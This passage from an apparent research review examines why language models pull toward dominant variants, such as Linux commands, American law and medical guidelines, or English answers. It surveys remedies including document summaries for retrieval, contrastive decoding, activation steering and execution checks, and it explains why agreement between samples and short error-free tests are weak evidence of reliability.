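Reuter and colleagues' remedy resembles the tags that developers put before documents in pretraining. A language model wrote a summary of about 150 characters for each document, and the researchers put it at the start of every passage from that document. Across four collections, this roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document. For the Evelozcity question, the search found the right agreement and clause. Summaries that followed lawyers' advice about distinguishing details worked no better overall. With those summaries, the search for the Evelozcity question found the right agreement but returned its opening lines, which were useless.

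When the variant is known, a developer can avoid much of the problem by searching only that variant's documents. A search limited to FreeBSD's manuals can't return a Linux manual. The collection still has to be complete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) points out that many states put important rules in regulations or agency guidance, which a search of statutes alone will miss.

Even when a search finds the right page, the other results can distract the model. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test of unfamiliar programming functions, found that models did worse with retrieved documentation than with ideal documentation. It suggests filtering out distracting examples.

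### When the model doesn't follow what it reads

Ashik and colleagues put the right documentation in the prompt and asked the models to reason first and then check their own code, but 195 of the 2,970 programs still did not use the change described. In 173 of these, the function still existed in a modified form, often with only one parameter changed. The models missed about 12% of such modifications but only about 1% of replacements and new functions. `sed -i` is a similar case, since the old and new forms are almost identical.

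Few of these failures were clearly directed errors. An automated judge found that 16.4% of them, or about 1% of all the programs, used only the old function. In another 42.1%, the model left out what the update required, and some of those programs may also have followed the old pattern. The newest of these models date from January 2025, so current ones may ignore documentation less often.

Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a stronger effect on the language of the answers. They translated 1,000 questions from each of three tests, along with the supporting passages, into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The prompt told the model to answer in the language of the question, and the worked examples were in that language too. On one of the tests, Llama 3 8B answered Chinese questions in Chinese 92.0% of the time when the passages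 were in Chinese, but only 68.4% of the time when the same passages were in English.

When the models answered in the wrong language, it was usually English, even if the passages were in Arabic or Russian, so they weren't simply copying the language of the passages. Many answers were right apart from the language. Translating the answers based on English passages into Chinese raised their overlap with the reference answers from 0.182 to 0.263, on a scale from 0 to 1.

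Li and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the software picks tokens. After the first few tokens, it multiplies the model's raw score for each token by 1.1 if the token belongs to the requested language and by 0.9 if it belongs to another. This raised the share of answers in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6% and the overlap with the reference answers to 0.306. Forbidding all other languages reduced the overlap to 0.155 and cut the models' reasoning short.

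Multiplying by 1.1 raises only positive scores, so the method can penalize some of the tokens it is meant to favor. The method also identifies a token's language mainly by its script. That works for Chinese and English, but Brazilian and European Portuguese use the same alphabet, and Linux and FreeBSD commands use most of the same tokens.

### Subtracting the dominant answer

*CoDA*, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, doesn't need to know which variant a token belongs to. It compares the model's predictions with and without part of the prompt:

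1. Mask one token of the prompt, such as "FreeBSD", and have the model predict the next token from both versions.
2. In each version, keep only the candidates that are at least 1% as probable as the most probable one.
3. Decide whether the model is neglecting the masked token. If removing it hardly changes the familiar candidates, but a candidate that was plausible drops off the list, the model probably knows something that the dominant answer is suppressing.
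4. Subtract the masked prompt's preference from the full prompt's, and choose the candidate with the highest result.

For a candidate *y* that is on both lists, the score is:

score(*y*) = log p(*y* | full prompt) − log p(*y* | masked prompt)

If a candidate appears only on the full prompt's list, its masked probability may be tiny, and subtracting its logarithm would inflate the score. CoDA instead subtracts the lowest masked log-probability among the candidates that the token made less likely.

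Suppose a user asks how to edit a file in place on FreeBSD, and the model has written `sed -i`. The probabilities below are invented, and each continuation counts as one token.

| Continuation | Full prompt | "FreeBSD" masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'s/` (Linux) | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.41 |
| `''` (FreeBSD) | 0.30 | 0.004 | 1.61 |
| `.bak` (either) | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.18 |

Greedy decoding would choose the Linux continuation. With "FreeBSD" masked, the probability of the FreeBSD continuation falls below 1% of the most probable one's, so CoDA subtracts log 0.06 instead of log 0.004. The FreeBSD continuation therefore scores log 0.30 − log 0.06 = 1.61, the highest of the three.

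To detect neglect in step 3, CoDA adds up the negative scores (here −0.59) and the score of any candidate that dropped off the list (here 1.61). The total, 1.02, is positive, so CoDA identifies "FreeBSD" as overshadowed.

This step is essential because subtraction alone can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.95 with the full prompt and 0.96 with the masked one, while a wrong answer has 0.02 and 0.01. The wrong answer gets the higher score because its probability doubles when the prompt includes the masked word. But the total in step 3 is slightly negative, so CoDA doesn't change the prediction.

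The largest reported gains over greedy decoding are 27.9 percentage points on *Overshadow*, 13.1 on *MemoTrap* and 18.3 on *NQ-Swap*. *Overshadow* contains the researchers' own unequal pairs of facts, and the result below is for random tokens. In *MemoTrap*, models must finish proverbs with an unusual word. *NQ-Swap* replaces the answer in a passage and tests whether the model follows the altered text.

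| Benchmark | Model | Greedy decoding | Best alternative | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadow | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 34.6% | 49.5% |
| MemoTrap | Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.8% | 34.7% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap | Llama 2 7B Chat | 8.5% | 19.2% | 26.8% |

The best alternative to CoDA on Overshadow was DoLa, which contrasts predictions from different layers of the model. The best on MemoTrap was asking the model to review its own answers, and the best on NQ-Swap was step-by-step reasoning. CoDA had little effect on general ability. With CoDA, Llama 2 7B lost 1.8 points on one common-sense test and 1.5 on a broad knowledge test, and gained slightly on three others.

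Both models are from 2023, and even with CoDA they got more than half the answers wrong. The detector's accuracy was only 18–53%, depending on the test, although the models did much worse when asked to predict their own errors (0–5%). Checking every token of a long prompt is slow, and masking one token may not hide a multi-word name such as "New South Wales". A user who already knows the cue could mask the whole name and skip the search. CoDA can't supply a rule that the model never learned, and it needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

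### Editing the model's internal state

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces *activations*, lists of numbers that represent intermediate results. Changing these numbers can change the answer without retraining the model.

Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) ran the most thorough test of this approach to interference in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*. They studied two models that transcribe speech as phonetic symbols and one that generates speech from such symbols. When a recording switches between French and English, a model may transcribe the English *r* as the French one. Across the three models, combining two languages reduced recall by 32–79% for sounds that only one of them has, and by far less for sounds that both share. The two kinds of sound served the same purpose as diverging and shared items in a test of variants.

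To find the cause, the researchers averaged each model's activations for 16 languages. The differences between these averages lie along 15 directions, which make up less than 2% of the model's dimensions. They then took recordings in one language and replaced only that part of the activations:

new activation = *h* − P(*h*) + P(*c*)

Here *h* is the original activation, *c* is the average for another language, and P keeps only the part that lies along the 15 language directions. After the edit, the two transcription models lost 86–88% of their recall for sounds found only in the original language and began to write sounds found only in the other language.

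Any change to the activations might damage a transcript, so Yanuka and colleagues repeated the edit with changes of the same size along 15 random directions. Recall fell by only 0.03–0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35–0.78 for the language directions. In another control, editing towards a third language produced almost none of the second language's distinctive sounds. The language directions therefore control which language's sounds the model uses.

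The repair uses the same equation but replaces *c* with the model's own activations for about two seconds of speech, so each part of the recording gets a language estimate based on the sounds around it. This removed 36% and 58% of the interference in the transcription models, and 34–69% in the speech generator, depending on how the researchers divided the input. On recordings in one language, the transcription models' error rates changed by at most about a third of a point.

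Text models also have directions for language. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found fewer than five features specific to each language they analyzed in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a language's strongest features made the model worse at predicting that language but barely affected the others. English was the exception, perhaps because its features are mixed with general concepts. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) likewise found that English occupied a larger region of a model's activation space than Chinese or Greek. Its method adjusts the strength of the edit to each input.

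Close variants may be harder to separate. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) found less distinct features for related languages such as Hindi and Bengali. Still, Elozeiri and colleagues got two Arabic models to write more in dialect. They subtracted each model's average activations for standard Arabic sentences from its average activations for the same sentences in a dialect, then added the difference while the model wrote. Amplifying a small set of dialect-specific units didn't work with standard Arabic prompts, probably because those units captured only 5–21% of the difference.

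Of the two models tested, ALLaM kept writing in the dialect after an edit to only the first 10–20 tokens, while Fanar needed the edit throughout. Stronger edits made ALLaM less coherent. Steering one feature can also disturb another. When *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered only the formality of a model's writing, about 10% of the outputs switched language, mostly to English.

The speech repair probably won't transfer to a question about FreeBSD. It works because the sounds near an English word are better evidence of English than the recording as a whole. In a `sed` question, the text around the command looks like Linux, and the only evidence for FreeBSD may be a single word further away, which a short window would leave out. Mixed-language text is a closer match, and *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) calculates a correction from the mixed input itself.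 None of these studies edited a model's choice between two operating systems or two states' laws.

### Checking the answer

An outside check doesn't depend on the model's bias toward common variants. The best way to check a command is to run it on a disposable copy of the right system, with the right version, and inspect the result. Inspecting the result is necessary because some wrong commands, such as the Linux command for setting the clock when used on another system, cause no error message.

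Running commands also helps find a correct answer that the model gives only some of the time. If a model gives the correct FreeBSD command in 30% of its samples, five independent samples will include it 83% of the time, and running them will show which one works. Asking a model to check itself is less effective. In Ashik and colleagues' experiment, among programs that used the new function, reasoning and self-checking raised the share that ran from 66% to about 74%. Running the code would have immediately exposed the remaining quarter or so that failed.

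Legal citations take more work to check, because a real statute can still be the wrong one. Someone has to confirm that it comes from the right jurisdiction, is in force and supports the answer. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, 8% of the flagged errors credited a statement to the wrong document and 4% got a document's jurisdiction wrong. Another 56% were mostly false alarms, in which the automated judge had penalized conversational wording, so the results of automated legal checks also need to be verified.

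A second pass can still help a model tell similar statutes apart. The system in *Which Changes Matter?* works backwards from each proposed statute to verify that it applies. When one or more statutes in a group of easily confused ones applied, the system selected exactly the right ones 88.71% of the time, compared with 58.57% for GPT-5.2 alone.

For dialects, a classifier can flag doubtful answers with little compute, but its scores can differ from those of a more accurate judge. When Ferreira and colleagues requested European Portuguese, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 57.1 out of 100 on the PeroVaz classifier and 47.7 with the more accurate model judge. Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.7 and 99.8. A PeroVaz cutoff of 50 would probably accept many of Llama's mixed replies, so setting the cutoff with replies labeled by native speakers is safer.

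## What does the pull mean for reliability where errors are costly?

Running a Linux command on FreeBSD often produces an error message, but a wrong medical or legal answer gives no such signal. Suppose a model tells a tenant in Sydney that a landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, which is the law in California. The answer reads well, and a quick web search appears to confirm it by turning up the California statute.

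An invented citation is easier to catch than a real statute from the wrong place, because anyone who looks it up finds nothing. The tenant in Sydney can look up the California statute, find it, and still not notice the mistake without checking whether it applies there. Someone who needs to ask about the rule is unlikely to know that California's is different. Wang and Suresh cite a guide to British employment disputes which warns that chatbots import foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines. A worker might discover such a mistake only after the deadline has passed.

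Asking the model for its source doesn't solve the problem. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), no model named the right medical guideline more than 60% of the time for any country, region or international body. Checking that a cited guideline exists also wouldn't catch a real guideline from the wrong country.

Local wording can also hide the error. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that mention the National Health Service or 999, Britain's emergency number, but apply criteria more typical of American medicine. These answers are blends, like the mixed Portuguese replies.

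Experts may also rely on a model most where they are least able to correct it. Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care physicians write treatment plans for 200 cases, then showed them an AI recommendation. The physicians left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases. The advice doubled the share of specialist plans that followed the guidelines, from 30.2% to 60.4%. But all the cases came from American guidance, so the study doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a recommendation based on another country's rule.

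### Another country's medical guidelines

Medical guidelines can conflict even when each is sound. For a suspected stroke, American protocols favor a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding, while French ones emphasize early MRI. For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026), Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues wrote 30 cases in which an American guideline on brain and spine imaging conflicts with a French, British, Canadian or European one.

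In early 2025 they gave the cases to three models: OpenAI's o3, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China. When the prompt named no guideline, each model followed the American one in 27 of the 30 cases. When the prompts were in French, the models still followed it in 24 to 26 cases. The prompt's language therefore mattered much less than in Wang and Suresh's test of English and Chinese.

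The researchers then named the guideline to follow. The table shows how often each model followed it correctly.

| Model | American guideline | Other guideline | Other guideline, with web search | Other guideline, with its full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 37% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral Large | 80% | 30% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87% | 30% | 50% | 87% |

The models could usually apply a foreign guideline when given its text, so many of the failures probably came from rules they hadn't learned or couldn't recall. Bazerbachi and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers matched the American guideline, so these figures aren't override rates. They also ran the last two tests on the developers' websites instead of through the API, which may explain part of the improvement.

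MedGemma 1.5, a medical model released in January 2026, did no better. With English prompts, it correctly followed 50% of the American guidelines and 3% of the others. But it is far smaller than the other three models, so the result isn't a fair test of whether medical training helps.

Bergamaschi and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models, using *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work with American and international editions. Software compared the two editions on 82 topics and produced 731 pairs of cases on which the editions give different advice. Although the prompt named the region, seven Gemini models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions. The published averages imply scores of about 69% and 58%.

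Web search raised the international score by 4.2 points and hardly changed the American one. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that a single search can miss recent changes or return competing American and older sources. Supplying the correct edition raised the international score by 18.9 points, to 77.0%. Supplying the wrong edition lowered scores below what the models achieved with no document.

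The models showed a similar weakness on recently revised recommendations. They averaged 70.9% on 630 such cases and often gave the superseded advice. With the revised edition, their average rose by 15 points.

Gemini models wrote these cases and graded the answers. Physicians checked the grader on other cases, but not on the regional or revised ones. The international editions draw partly on American guidelines. The gap is in the same direction as Bazerbachi and colleagues' result, but its exact size is uncertain.

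### Emergency numbers and units

Chatbots have also got emergency numbers wrong, though these are much simpler facts than treatment guidelines. A 2025 study tested 29 chatbots, 24 of them designed for mental health support, with messages from a simulated user at growing risk of suicide. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* adds that most of the chatbots gave American numbers, and that only just over half could give the right number after learning the user's location.

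The first figure reflects a default, since the chatbots didn't yet know where the user was. The second is more worrying, but neither account reports how many of the errors were still American numbers after the user had named a location.

There is little direct evidence about units and drug names. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, asked three older versions of ChatGPT for the normal ranges of laboratory tests, in 726,000 requests that named no country. For 75 of the measurements, fewer than 80% of the repeated answers used the same unit notation. Some differences were only in spelling, such as *liter* and *litre*, so the result shows inconsistency but not a pull towards American units.

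### Does agreement show that an answer is right?

An answer seems more trustworthy if a model gives it every time. Curran and colleagues tested this in their comparison of three cities. They asked each question ten times, counted how many responses were identical word for word, and had the lawyers grade only the most common one, which produced 900 graded responses.

The more often a response recurred, the less likely it was to contain a hallucination. The rank correlation between the number of matching responses and the hallucination rate was −0.89, where −1 would mean the rate fell at every step from one match to ten. For major hallucinations it was −0.94. For all hallucinations, the relationship was weaker for GPT-4o (−0.60) than for Claude (−0.88) or Gemini (−0.93).

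These correlations appear to compare average error rates at the ten levels of agreement, so they don't show how well agreement identifies a single bad answer. If the error rate fell steadily from 60% to 40% as agreement rose, the correlation would be −1, but two in five of the most consistent answers would still be wrong.

Agreement could be especially misleading for directed errors, which the lawyers didn't count separately. Suppose one model gives FreeBSD users the Linux command 97% of the time, and another gives them the correct FreeBSD command 70% of the time. If each model is sampled ten times independently, the first will give the Linux command all ten times in 74% of cases, while the second will be correct all ten times in only 3%. A user who relied on agreement would therefore prefer the first model, even though it is usually wrong.

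Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples. Larger models made these errors about as often as smaller ones, or slightly more often, but made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The table shows how well several methods detected each kind of error, across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions. The score is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

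| Warning sign | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Low token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's doubt when asked if the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same classifier combined with one for a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

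Disagreement between samples can't reveal these repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. The table's other rows are more informative because they show that a model also tends to assign high probabilities to its repeated errors and to endorse them when asked. The questions didn't involve competing variants, so we can't use the table to estimate how often directed errors are of this kind.

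Having a model review its own work may not help either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models produce something with a given property, then judge whether the result had it. The models whose judgments matched their output more often also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes in a physician-verified set. With only ten models, this doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does mean that a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is safe.

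A second model helps more when the two models make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated an error every time on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B did. Directed errors are likely to overlap more, since models share so much training text. In Bazerbachi and colleagues' test without a named guideline, each of the three models chose the American option in 27 of 30 cases, so all three must have chosen it in at least 21 of the same cases.

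Changing the cue is a more specific check. A user can ask the same question about Sydney and about Los Angeles and compare the answers. If the answers match, the model may have ignored the city, or the two places may have the same rule, so the user still has to check the local law. If they differ, the model has responded to the cue, but either answer could still be wrong.

### How many tests are enough?

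A short test without errors is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

| Tests passed without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
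|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

How much a test shows about reliability on the rare variant depends on how many of its questions concern that variant. If 5% of a 300-question test is about FreeBSD, a perfect score includes only 15 FreeBSD questions, so an error rate of up to 18% on FreeBSD questions remains plausible. If only three of those 15 are diverging items, the model could get most diverging items wrong in general and still have a reasonable chance of passing.

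A model with a 2% chance of error at each step has a 36% chance of completing 50 independent steps without a mistake (0.98⁵⁰). At a 1% error rate, the upper limit that 300 tests without an error can establish, the chance is 61%. A deployer would need about 2,900 tests without an error to be 95% confident that the chance is at least 95%.

An outside check at each step can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If it catches 90% of errors and someone corrects them, an error rate of 2% becomes 0.2%, and the chance of completing 50 steps without an error rises from 36% to 90%. But a reviewer with the same pull may catch far fewer directed errors than other errors. If it catches only half, the chance is 61%.

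Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. A model that has learned the wrong deadline for Sydney may use it in every case that depends on that deadline. This makes isolated mistakes less likely and long runs of the same mistake more likely.

### What a good score on the dominant variant shows

A high score on American cases shows that a model can understand a case and apply rules it knows. Some of this ability will carry over to a rare variant, especially where the rules are the same. But the score doesn't show how the model will do on items where the rules differ. A deployer can't estimate that by subtracting a standard amount, because the gap was about 11 points in Bergamaschi and colleagues' test and 40 to 57 points in Bazerbachi and colleagues'.

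The model that does best on the dominant variant may not do best on the others. Of the three models, DeepSeek R1 was the best at following American guidelines, while o3 was the worst on those and the best on the others. With 30 cases of each kind, these differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason to test every candidate model on the variant its users need.

Before relying on a model for a rare variant, a deployer should test it on items where that variant differs from the common one, using the prompts, documents and search tools that users will have. The lower the error rate the deployer can tolerate, the more items the test needs. Some of the searches should return documents for the common variant, because the Gemini models did worse when given the wrong edition. The deployer should repeat the test when the model or the local rules change.

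Some serious errors can be prevented without sampling the model. A country has only a few emergency numbers, so an application can take them from a verified list instead. When a question doesn't give a location, Wang and Suresh advise asking for it or stating which place the answer covers. If the answer says that the 21-day deadline applies in California, the tenant in Sydney can see that it's the wrong deadline.
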